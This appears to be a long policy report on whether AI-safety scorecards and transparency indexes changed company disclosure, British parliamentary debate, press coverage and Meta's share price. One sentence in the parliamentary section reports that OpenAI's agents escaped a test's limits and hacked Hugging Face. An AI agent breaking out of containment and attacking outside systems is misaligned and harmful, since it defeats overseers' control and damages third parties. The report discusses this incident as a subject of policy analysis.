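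Meta told the Institute in 2026 that it was developing a way for staff to report AI dangers, including any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 and a similar Illinois bill use the same phrase, so Meta evidently based its answer on the law. The survey made the plan public but probably didn't prompt it.

### Stanford's transparency index

The best measurements of what companies disclose to a grader come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and other universities have used it to score developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal a model's size or the sources of its training data. Since the second edition, they have asked each company to send a report on these indicators. The averages below are calculated from the scores and changes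 in CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

| Edition | Average score out of 100 | Companies that agreed to report | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | – | Original |
| May 2024 | 58 | 74% of those asked | Unchanged |
| December 2025 | 41 | 30% of those asked | Revised and stricter |

Between the first two editions, the average number of indicators a company satisfied rose by about 21. Both editions used the same indicators, so the rise did not come from an easier test. Some of it could reflect a different set of companies, but asking companies for reports very likely brought out much new information. The rise took only seven months, which suggests that companies mostly wrote down things they already knew. A company can reveal the size of a model or the source of its data without changing how it builds its models.

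About half of the 17-point fall in the average score in December 2025 came from adding four new companies, rather than from companies disclosing less. DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies must have averaged about 50. Stricter indicators presumably account for part of the remaining fall, so nobody can tell from the averages how much less these nine disclosed than before.

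Participation is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on the indicators. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions. All nine sent reports in 2024, and seven did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers wrote the reports for the other two, Anthropic and Mistral.

Mistral and Anthropic both left the work to the researchers. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, the largest drop of any company, while Anthropic's fell by less than 10. Meta and OpenAI sent reports, but their scores still fell, by 29 and 14 points. The two companies whose scores rose, IBM and Writer, had also sent reports.

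Anthropic stopped reporting to Stanford in the same year that it began answering the Future of Life Institute. A company that answers one survey has therefore not necessarily become more open in general. Each questionnaire takes staff time, and a company may choose the grader whose audience it cares about more.

IBM's result shows that transparency can be very different from the kind of safety the Seoul commitments describe. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, when it still had not published the safety framework it had promised at Seoul. The researchers found that companies selling to other businesses are considerably more transparent than the rest. IBM is probably giving its customers the documentation they want, and those customers have little reason to ask for a plan to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

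### The companies' objections

Mistral has made the most direct objection to a grade. After coming last in July 2026, it told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mistral argued that its business customers decide how to adapt these models and can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that there is a risk in letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on that risk.

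The objection has some basis. One indicator covers whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once the model is on someone else's computer. In the first edition of the index, the reviewers criticised Meta for publishing its models' weights because malicious users could easily remove the safeguards. Mistral's customers may well add good controls, but someone with bad intentions can download the same model and use it without them.

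However, open weights can't explain most of Mistral's grade. The company got an F in five of the six domains, and a company that publishes its models' weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Alibaba Cloud also releases open-weight models, and it got a C- for current harms, the domain that contains the indicator on safeguards. With that grade, Mistral's overall score would have risen from 0.33 to at most 0.61, which is still an F.

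Mistral's point about independent scrutiny would also be more persuasive if the company disclosed more. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM gave it no points for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture. The concern about concentrated power is a fairer criticism of the index, because the Institute itself lists concentration of power among the harms its benchmarks don't capture.

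Companies raise other objections in their survey answers. The Institute asked whether they had trained their newest model to excel at dangerous tasks, as a test of how much harm a determined misuser could do with it. OpenAI said it had not done this for GPT-5.5. It argued that, for a model whose weights it keeps private, it was enough to test a version trained to be helpful without refusing. OpenAI had run the more demanding test on gpt-oss, its open-weight model. If its reasoning is right, open-weight developers should face stricter tests than developers that keep their weights private, which is the opposite of what Mistral wants.

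OpenAI also objected to the wording of a question about which forms of retaliation its policy prohibits. It argued that a general ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion and pay cuts because the law already treats them as retaliation. The Institute gave OpenAI full marks for the item, which suggests it accepted the argument.

Google DeepMind seemed to be replying to the previous edition when it discussed paying its testers. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute had questioned whether the company selected and paid its own evaluators. Google DeepMind defended the payments as fair compensation and said it checks each tester's independence. The criticism also covered how testers are selected, but the company didn't offer to let anyone else choose them.

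Another weakness of the index is that it rewards companies for cooperating with the Institute. One indicator gives credit for answering the Institute's survey, and another for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which the Institute had recruited public figures to sign. A company could reasonably oppose such a ban and still manage its risks well. The endorsement indicator seems to have little effect on grades, since Z.ai got a D for information sharing even though its chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey.

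### Does answering make a company safer?

Companies that answer the survey do not reliably get better safety grades from the Institute. Anthropic came first in the first two editions without answering. Z.ai has answered all four surveys but still has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy.

Answering the graders has little direct effect on a company's score. In 2024 the Institute took one grade step off the transparency grade of any company that didn't engage, which lowered its overall score by about 0.05. In 2026 answering was one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if reviewers weighted the indicators equally, full marks for answering would add about 0.07 to the overall score.

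Recent grades for information sharing do not clearly show a larger effect. Meta began answering the graders and rose from D- to D+, while xAI stopped and fell from C to D. But DeepSeek, which has never answered, fell just as far as xAI, from C- to D-.

The content of the answers can matter more, as Google DeepMind's whistleblowing score shows. Most of the questions are multiple choice, and it is usually obvious which option would impress a reviewer. Law schools found ways to improve their rankings without improving their teaching, and an AI company could similarly raise its grade just by ticking a box. The risk of being caught may deter outright lies, since employees can read the published answers and know whether they are true.

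A good answer about a whistleblowing policy is also weak evidence of what happens when someone uses it. Meta's whistleblowing rules scored 4.7 out of 10 while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. None of the nine companies earned any points for measuring how well its reporting system works or for having outsiders certify it.

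OpenAI has admitted that broad internal use of its models comes before outside testing. The Institute has recorded this and asked OpenAI to reverse the order, and the company's next answer could show whether the survey can change practice. If OpenAI reports that outside testing came first, and the testers confirm the dates, the company will have changed how it handles a dangerous model. The Institute would still have to show that its request was the reason.

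## Have summit hosts, ministers and parliaments used the grades?

In ten statements to Parliament on AI safety between July 2025 and mid-2026, British ministers never mentioned a grade. In three they said companies should keep the Seoul commitments, and in the other seven they mentioned neither the commitments nor anyone's assessment of them. Members of both Houses were more willing to accuse companies of breaking promises, but they didn't cite grades either.

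These findings come from a search of British debates, written answers and committee records. The search did not cover official documents from South Korea, France or India, so it doesn't show whether those governments used the grades. Britain is still probably the most useful host to study, because it held the first summit and co-hosted the second. Shortly before the first, it also asked companies to publish safety policies, which researchers promptly graded.

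### The scores before Bletchley Park

On 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley Park summit opened, the British government published a list of 42 practices for developers of the most advanced AI. Six companies published their safety policies the same day, at the government's request. Fifteen researchers then compared the policies with the list, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the results as *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023).

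A company got two points for each practice its policy met, one for each it might have met and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The letter grades in the table follow the researchers' scale, where an A starts at 90% and anything below 50% is an F.

| Company | Score | Letter | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls and audits of training data |
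| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Capability scaling policy not yet published |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Relied on OpenAI's unfinished capability scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Capability scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting on models and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | F | Securing model weights, preventing misuse |

Google DeepMind and Microsoft beat OpenAI by about one point out of 84, the difference between "meets" and "maybe meets" on a single practice. The gap between Anthropic and Meta is about 29 points, too large to be explained by a few borderline judgments. But part of that gap reflects a disagreement about policy, because Meta chose to publish its models' weights.

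Anthropic lost points partly because it seems to have thought the government's request about data covered only its users' data. So the scores measured how well companies had understood the request as well as how safe their policies were. The researchers called their work a rapid review and put the scoring spreadsheet online so that readers could change the scores and see how the totals changed.

The government itself clearly influenced the companies. It asked for six policies and received all six on one day, before anyone had scored them. It is harder to establish what the government did with the scores, because the search did not cover its reaction to them.

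The scores may have influenced the Seoul text. In October 2023 only Anthropic had published a policy on "responsible capability scaling", a plan for increasing precautions as models become more dangerous. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues said that publishing such policies was a particular priority. Seven months later the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to promise safety frameworks, which are much the same as these policies.

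The order of events is consistent with the scores having influenced the Seoul promise, but any official who read the six replies would have noticed this gap without them. Responsible capability scaling was already a category in the government's own list. Google DeepMind had written in its reply that it was still preparing its approach, and OpenAI's policy was also unfinished. The scores may have put some extra pressure on the companies, but the government would probably have wanted the Seoul promise anyway.

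The review also contained criticism that only the government could act on. Every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which suggested to the researchers that the wording was too loose. No company's policy met the practices of inviting outsiders to assess its training data or preparing to withdraw a model quickly in the worst cases of misuse. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments.

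A ministry could do more with a finding like the last one than with a ranking, because it could ask the whole industry for the missing information. But the government had a more direct way to get that information: in the same year, it set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test companies' models itself.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most detailed accusation that British legislators have made against a signatory concerns Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without one. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, explains that this mattered because Google and the other signatories had promised at Seoul to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government institutes, had taken part in the testing. A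 company would normally do both in a model card.

Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the release, and one expert in AI governance called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google treated the March release as a "preview" and said in May that it would publish a more detailed technical report with the final version. A longer report appeared in late June.

By then, someone in Parliament had started asking questions. The first, dated 24 June, was whether the technology secretary would talk to Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior minister in the department, replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She said the AI Security Institute was in ongoing discussions with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, about putting their frameworks into practice. Her answer appears in *Google*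 (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

The next question was what assessment the minister had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro specifically. Clark's answer of 7 July, in a second Parallel Parliament page titled *Google* (2025), was almost word for word the same as the first and contained no assessment. On the same day she answered a broader question about how the government would help ensure that every signatory honoured its promises. She again mentioned the expectation and the discussions, but no further steps, in that reply, which is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

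In both answers about Google, Clark also welcomed the company's "recently published framework" because it prioritised the risk of deception by AI models and included plans to publish safety cases. This didn't answer the question of whether Google had kept its promises when it released a particular model, because a framework sets out what a company intends to do.

Clark's praise was also more generous than the graders' view. SaferAI scored the framework at 20% in the same month that she gave her answers. By December, Google DeepMind had weakened parts of the framework, including the safety cases she had praised.

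The matter reached the House of Lords on 21 July. Viscount Colville of Culross asked whether the missing "safety card" strengthened the case for making safety testing a legal requirement, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. He said companies had made the promise at Bletchley Park, but they made it at Seoul. Lord Vallance, the minister, replied that safety was very important and described the AI Security Institute's work with companies, but didn't say whether Google had broken its promise.

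On 29 August PauseAI, an activist group, published an open letter to Google DeepMind signed by 60 British lawmakers. PauseAI's members had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. The letter called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories objected to the model card's lack of substantive detail about outside evaluations and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the AI Security Institute had tested the model.

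They asked Google to do three things, as Nolan reported:

- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model;
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, and say exactly when they did so.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said that its models undergo rigorous checks by the AI Security Institute and other outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But Google also said that the institute received the model only after its release.

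Much of the dispute depends on when a model counts as deployed. If a preview counts, Google's first documentation was three weeks late, and the institute's tests came too late to affect the decision to release. If only the final version counts, Google can argue that its June report met the commitment. The Seoul text doesn't set a date for reporting on each model, which gives that argument some support. But the lawmakers had the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because the public could use the model from March and calling it a preview did not reduce any risk it posed.

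The charge against Google DeepMind probably spread more easily because it concerned a specific breach. Anyone can check whether a document existed on a given date, but a legislator who quotes a grade has to defend someone else's criteria and weights. Google DeepMind also came third of seven in the AI Safety Index of July 2025, so a campaign based on that ranking would have started with DeepSeek or Z.ai instead.

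The letter would have been better if it had compared companies, because Google was not the only one to disclose little that spring. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". PauseAI may have chosen Google partly because Google DeepMind is based in London and British lawmakers therefore have a better chance of influencing it.

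Google seems to have handled its next major model differently. In a January 2026 question, a parliamentarian assumed that the AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 3 before its release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had allowed the same (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If that assumption is right, Google fixed the most serious problem in the Gemini 2.5 case within a year.

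The letter may have contributed to this. It had embarrassed Google over exactly this point, although the lawmakers asked the company to disclose its testing arrangements, not to test earlier. Another possible explanation is the EU's Code of Practice. Google had signed the Code, and the legal obligations behind it took effect in the same month as the letter.

Disclosure improved less clearly, since the summary in Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card left out the small changes made after testing.

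### Ten ministerial statements

The table sorts what members of Parliament raised, and what ministers replied, into four classes: a grade, a shortfall without a grade, commitments only, or neither. "Shortfall" means a claim that companies had broken promises or that voluntary promises were failing. "Commitments only" means the speaker mentioned what companies had promised without judging whether they had done it.

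| Date | Occasion | Members raised | Minister mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2025 | Written answer on talks with Google | Commitments only | Commitments only |
| 7 July 2025 | Written answer on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commitments only | Commitments only |
| 7 July 2025 | Written answer on all signatories | Commitments only | Commitments only |
| 21 July 2025 | Lords exchange on AI legislation | Shortfall | Neither |
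| December 2025 | Commons debate on AI safety | Shortfall | Neither |
| 8 January 2026 | Lords debate on keeping AI controllable | Shortfall | Neither |
| 29 January 2026 | Lords debate on a superintelligence moratorium | Neither | Neither |
| 3 February 2026 | Lords question on superintelligence | Shortfall | Neither |
| 25 February 2026 | Evidence to a committee on human rights | Neither | Neither |
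| Mid-2026 | Lords debate on an AI bill | Neither | Neither |

The first class has no entries in either column. Ministers also never named a shortfall, even the four times a member raised one with them.

The Commons debate of December 2025, republished by Westminster Brief, was the best opportunity for someone to cite a grade, because it was about AI safety in general and the Future of Life Institute had issued a new edition of its index on 2 December. More than a dozen MPs spoke, and none cited the index. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, came closest to the subject. She said she had put parliamentary questions on the issue and did not "completely agree" with the government that AI companies were conforming with international agreements. Her wording implies that ministers think the companies are conforming, which goes further than Clark's answers. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, responded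 to several of her other points but not to that one.

Peers spoke in equally general terms. In January 2026, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said that "voluntary approaches are failing" (Hansard, 2026). In February, Baroness Berger told the minister that leading AI companies had "repeatedly made safety pledges they have then failed to keep". Lord Leong replied, according to Hansard for that day, that the government would legislate where necessary, but carefully. Neither Clement-Jones nor Berger named a company or a broken promise. They could have taken both from the Seoul Commitment Tracker, and a minister would have found a named company harder to ignore than a general complaint.

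The grades' absence from the other debates is less significant, because those debates were mostly about whether to ban or regulate superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at everything. A peer who thinks nobody can control such a system has little reason to care which company has the best safety policy.

Even in those debates, a grader's finding that no company scored above a C+ would have been useful, but speakers had other evidence easier to quote. In the debate of 29 January, recorded in Hansard, they quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Nobel laureates and a survey of AI researchers. Several thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for its support. PauseAI had sent all MPs a briefing before the December debate. Campaign groups like these seem to decide much of what is raised in parliamentary debates on AI, so a grader that wants MPs to quote its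 results might do well to approach the groups first.

Parliamentarians do cite rankings that include Britain. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate on a moratorium, pointed out that Britain was third in the world for investment in AI. In the Lords debate of mid-2026, one peer asked what the government made of Britain's position in the Sovereign AI Power Index, which measures countries' capabilities in areas such as computing, data and talent. The governments studied in research on the World Bank's business rankings also cared about their own positions. The safety graders rank companies, most of them American, so a minister has much less to gain or lose from the result.

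### Why ministers may not need the grades

British ministers have their own source of information about AI companies, the AI Security Institute. It had tested more than 30 models by early 2026, a figure ministers repeatedly cited in debates. When Lord Hunt raised the institute's research in January, Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, described it as advice, according to Hansard. The government later told the Lords that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of the institute's findings. In the same debate, a peer said the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, for safety testing.

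A minister can learn little about how dangerous a model is from a grade based mostly on published documents, compared with what the institute's tests show. Those tests measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, while the tracker was built to show whether a company had kept its word. The institute may well have a view on that too, since it discusses the frameworks with the companies, but if so, the government keeps it private. When a member asked in early 2026 what the department knew about the institute's assessment of xAI's model, Narayan answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026). He had said the same in reply to the question about Gemini 3.

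Members of Parliament therefore can't use the institute's knowledge to judge whether companies have kept their promises. An outside grade would be more useful to them than to anyone else in the British system, but they haven't used one.

Ministers may also have a reason not to criticise companies publicly, because the institute depends on voluntary agreements for access to their models. Lord Tarassenko pointed this out in the debate on a moratorium, when he asked the government to consider compelling companies to open their models to testing. If a minister read out a company's F in Parliament, that company might be less willing to give the institute access to a model before release.

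The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and Meta has put $1 million into a scheme that brings AI experts into the civil service. No minister has given any of these ties as a reason for not discussing compliance. The record is equally consistent with another explanation, that the grades never reached ministers' briefing notes.

Parliament has responded more to events than to report cards. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies "remain sufficient in light of this incident". In her letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked about reporting rules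 and testing before release, but didn't mention any company's grade.

An MP had already asked a similar question in the Commons. According to Westminster Brief, the minister cited existing regulation, new powers over chatbots and the AI Security Institute in reply. Ministers had given much the same answer a year earlier to questions about the missing model card. These replies suggest that a better-sourced question might not have received a better answer.

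### From Paris to Delhi

The frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, so France was the natural host to check whether they had arrived. No grader had assessed compliance while French officials were preparing, because the tracker went online only on the summit's opening day. Organisers who wanted a count of the companies that had complied would have had to make one quickly or commission one in advance.

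Britain, which had done as much as anyone to obtain the promise, did not sign the Paris declaration. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that sixty countries did. Days before the summit, the British government was still updating the list of signatories to the promise, while the Midas Project worked out which of them had kept it.

South Korea, the other government behind the Seoul commitments, has since passed the AI Basic Act. Clement-Jones listed it among the foreign measures that he thought had left Britain behind. A government with its own statute has less need for voluntary commitments, and therefore for grades that show whether companies keep them.

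At the Delhi summit in February 2026, companies promised to study how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These promises may be worthwhile, but a company could keep them in full without having a safety framework. They are also hard for the existing graders to assess, because the tracker's method of checking published frameworks wouldn't suit a promise to do research.

Narayan gave the fullest account of Delhi by a British minister on 25 February, days after he returned, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that discussion had moved from abstract, long-term questions towards people's daily experience, and he welcomed the change. He described Bletchley as "a very insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people, and said that Delhi had 250,000, including faith leaders. He also said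 that he had talked with the Indian government and others about child safety and violence against women and girls.

Narayan mentioned neither the Seoul commitments nor any grade, and his account helps to explain why. The commitments are about severe risks from the most advanced models. If ministers regard those risks as last year's subject, they are unlikely to ask which companies have kept their promises. The committee could have brought up the commitments, since it had heard from Microsoft and Meta earlier that afternoon and from Google before that. All three are signatories, and the tracker had graded them.

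Severe risks remained on the government's agenda. Narayan told the committee that in Delhi Britain had helped to launch the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He also defended the AI Security Institute's work on models before their release. Asked whether the institute should have a basis in law, he said its access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and he saw no need for reform. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in June a minister still named the summit series among the ways Britain works with other countries on AI. The summits have therefore continued, and governments could use them to review old promises if they wished.

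### The United Nations agency that cited the tracker

The clearest official use of a grade is by the ITU, which has never hosted one of these summits. Its 2025 governance report cites the Seoul Commitment Tracker in a passage on what the summits had achieved. The report cites the British government for what the companies promised and the tracker for whether they kept the promise, presumably because the governments that obtained the promise had not published their own count.

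The ITU left out the letter grades and gave only the number of companies that had met the commitments fully, partly or not at all. It concluded that corporate engagement was uneven, but didn't identify the companies in each group. The passage names Samsung, which was probably among the six that fell short, only as a signatory.

The citation posed little threat to any company, but the ITU's readers, who include governments, learned from it that most signatories had not fully kept the promise. The ITU cited the tracker's finding on whether companies did what they said they would, which is also the basis of the charge against Google. It did not cite the tracker's opinion of how good the frameworks were, which is most of what a letter grade adds.

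## Did press coverage of low grades have measurable consequences?

A search of press reports and share prices found no measurable harm to any company from the coverage. Meta's shares closed at a record high on the day it got an F, and they didn't fall afterwards by more than they might on an ordinary day. The search did not cover shareholder proposals, investor letters, prospectuses, customers' decisions, government purchasing, resignations or legislative staff's analyses of bills. Whether grades had an effect in those areas is unknown, though other evidence makes some effects more plausible than others.

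### What the press reported

Of the outlets in the search, TIME followed the grades most closely. Its article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported SaferAI's first ratings on the day they came out. xAI scored 0 out of 5 because it had published almost nothing about managing risk. TIME then covered the first AI Safety Index that December and returned to the subject in July 2025, when SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published new grades on the same day.

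The Future of Life Institute lists ten pieces of coverage for the first edition of its index, seven of them published within a week of the release. Tom's Guide put the worst grade in its headline, *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Fortune treated the index as one of several recent signs that AI companies weren't doing enough. France 24 reported the low scores in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit, so French officials could have seen them in their own country's media.

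The table shows what some of the main stories led with and how the companies replied.

| Round | Outlet | Lead | Companies' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | TIME (Chow) | xAI was the "worst offender" | None in the story |
| December 2024 | TIME | Companies were neglecting safety in the race for powerful AI | Five did not respond, and TIME could not reach Zhipu.ai |
| December 2024 | Tom's Guide | Meta got an F | None in the story |
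| July 2025 | TIME | Risk management was "unacceptable" across the industry | Google DeepMind objected |
| July 2025 | Semafor | Risk management was weak, even at Anthropic | Google DeepMind's statement to TIME |
| December 2025 | Fortune (Kulp) | Companies got Ds and Fs for existential safety | None in the story |
| July 2026 | Axios | Companies had weakened their safety commitments | Mistral objected |

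Fortune covered the index again a year after its first story, reprinting an article from Tech Brew, a technology newsletter. The search found one story on the grades from Semafor and one from Axios.

Early stories tended to single out one company, but later ones mostly described failure across the industry. The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) is typical of the later stories. In December 2025, Euronews (2025) likewise reported that eight leading companies had no credible plans to prevent catastrophic risks, and the Los Angeles Times ran *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* (Lee, 2025). Describing the whole industry this way may be a fair summary of the results, but it puts less pressure on any one company, because its managers can conclude that competitors are no better.

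The companies' replies are the only response to the coverage directly visible to outsiders. In December 2024, none of the five companies TIME contacted commented. In July 2025, Google DeepMind told TIME that the two reports didn't account for all of its safety work. xAI's reply to the December 2025 edition, in a news report carried by LexisNexis, was "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic response. In July 2026, Mistral gave Axios a substantive argument about how the index treats open-weight models. Companies now sometimes think the grades are worth answering, but a press statement takes little effort.

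### Meta's share price after its F

If investors thought that an F would cost Meta customers, staff or political goodwill, they should have been willing to pay less for its shares. An event study tests for this. Pacicco, Vena and Venegoni give the central formula, which in words is:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return is what the share would have earned without the event. Researchers usually predict it from the market:

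expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly the share moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period. They then choose the days on which the news could have affected the price, add up the abnormal returns for those days, and test whether the total is larger than chance would produce.

*AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) dates the Institute's first index to Wednesday 11 December 2024 and TIME's story to the following day, so a two-day window covers both the release and the first prominent report. Meta closed at $632.68 on the Wednesday, up $13.36, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2024). The S&P 500, which tracks large American companies, rose from 6,034.91 to 6,084.19.

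The S&P 500 fell to 6,051.25 on Thursday, 12 December 2024, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 12/12/2024* (2024). Meta fell about 0.3% that day, according to Options Analysis Suite's *META Options History* (2024), whose prices differ slightly from the official closing prices. ConvexTrade's *Meta (META) in 2024* confirms that the share fell, because it dates the highest close of the year to the day before.

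For a simple estimate, suppose that α is zero and β is one, so that the expected return is just the market's return.

| | 11 December | 12 December |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's actual return | +2.16% | −0.30% |
| S&P 500's return | +0.82% | −0.54% |
| Abnormal return | +1.34% | +0.24% |

Meta's abnormal returns over the two days add up to about +1.6%. Its stock did better than the market after the F, which is the opposite of what a harmful grade would cause. The result hardly depends on β because the market moved so little. With a β of 1.5, the total would still be about +1.4%.

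Nobody should conclude that investors liked the F. The question is whether a move of 1.6% is unusual, and it isn't. If daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the total over two independent days has a standard deviation of 1.5% × √2, or about 2.1%. Chance alone keeps the total within 1.96 standard deviations 95% of the time, so the smallest move that would count as statistically significant is:

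1.96 × 1.5% × √2 ≈ 4.2%

A move of at least 1.6% in one direction or the other would happen by chance about 46% of the time.

Assuming 1.5% is reasonable for Meta. Options Analysis Suite puts Meta's share price volatility over the previous 20 trading days at 27–28% a year, or about 1.7% a day. That figure includes market-wide movements, which an event study removes. Using 1.7% anyway would raise the threshold to about 4.7%.

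The test is therefore very insensitive. A 4.2% loss is $42 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, so an F could have cost Meta's shareholders several billion dollars without the test detecting it. The test would detect even a true loss of 4.2% only about half the time, and the loss would have to be nearly 6% to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The date is also a problem. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* lists the conditions for treating an abnormal return as the effect of an event, including that nobody anticipated it and that no other important news arrived at the same time. Investors probably didn't know the F was coming, although SaferAI had called Meta's risk management "very weak" ten weeks earlier. But the second condition clearly fails, because on 11 December the American government published inflation figures that made an interest rate cut more likely, and technology shares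 rose sharply. Alphabet gained 5.5% on the day that Google DeepMind, which it owns, got a D+.

Comparing Meta with other technology shares removes some of that news. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many of them, rose about 1.8% on the Wednesday and fell 0.7% on the Thursday. Measured against that index, Meta's two-day abnormal return falls to about +0.7%. According to *Event Studies in Finance*, choosing a simple market model over a more elaborate one makes almost no difference over three to five days. Here the choice of index halves the estimate, but both figures are well below 4.2%.

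Combining several grades would make the test more sensitive. The four editions of the AI Safety Index include at least ten grades for companies that were publicly traded or had a publicly traded parent: four each for Meta and Google DeepMind, and two for Alibaba Cloud. If the ten results were independent and equally volatile, an average abnormal return beyond about 1.3% would be significant. They aren't independent, because several companies got their grades on the same day and technology shares tend to move together. Some of the grades were also Cs, which would dilute any effect of the Ds and Fs.

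### Companies without a share price

This test requires daily share prices to calculate a company's actual return, so it cannot include companies that were private when they were graded. Of the six companies in the first index, only Meta and Google DeepMind's parent had publicly traded shares, which rules out Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

Private companies negotiate their valuations with investors in funding rounds that are usually months apart. Between a low grade and the next round, a company may release a new model, win large contracts or lose several of its founders. To isolate the grade's effect, a researcher would have to know what investors would have paid without it, and there is no market model to predict that. If the company later goes public, an event study can cover only the grades it receives after that.

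This leaves out some of the most interesting cases, such as xAI, which had the lowest score in SaferAI's first ratings and a D- in the first index. Its investors could have cared a great deal or not at all without leaving any public trace. Meta is a poor substitute because it makes most of its money from advertising, so even investors who took its F seriously might reasonably have thought the grade concerned a small part of the business.

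### Investors, customers and staff

Shareholders can pressure a company without selling their shares, by writing to the board or by filing a proposal for a vote at the annual meeting. A proposal that quoted a grade would be good evidence that an investor had used it, and the vote would show how many others agreed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so a proposal from other shareholders could embarrass him but couldn't pass without his support.

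Prospectuses are another possible source of evidence, because a company about to sell shares to the public has to describe the risks that could hurt its business. If it named low safety grades among them, its lawyers must at least have noticed the grades. That wouldn't do much to show that the grades had hurt the company, since lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of.

In Doshi and colleagues' experiment, a low rank deterred investors from a country when they knew little else about it. People who invest in AI companies can look at revenue, products and competitors, and a letter grade for safety adds little to that information.

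Customers are less likely than investors to have seen the grades, though some coverage addressed customers directly. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* presented the December 2025 edition as news about the apps people use. But a reader who wanted a safer chatbot had little to choose from. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a C+ in that edition and Google DeepMind had a C, so someone who left ChatGPT for Gemini would have moved to a slightly lower grade.

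Business customers have more reason to compare suppliers, and there are small signs that the grades reached them. The Institute's list of coverage includes an article on AI risk management by Samsung SDS, a Korean company that sells IT services. Carrier Management (2025), a trade magazine for insurance executives, reported on the December 2025 edition. Insurers could in principle charge companies with low grades more for cover, but the magazine's report shows only that insurers had the chance to learn about the grades. A policy or contract that set a minimum grade would be much stronger evidence of an effect.

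Low grades could affect companies more through their staff than through their customers, but in the press coverage the staff criticism came before the grades. TIME's report on the first index repeated an accusation by the former leader of an OpenAI safety team that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. He had made that accusation before SaferAI or the Institute issued any grade. People who work on safety inside a company know its faults better than a panel that relies mostly on public documents, so a resignation soon after a low grade would not be evidence of an effect unless the person mentioned the grade.

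### Defence contracts and state laws

Governments also buy AI, and a purchasing office could refuse a supplier with a low grade. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts to xAI and other AI companies. xAI's grades of 18% from SaferAI and D from the Future of Life Institute came out on July 17, probably too late to affect those contracts. But xAI already had its earlier grades of 0 out of 5 and D-, and these evidently did not prevent the award.

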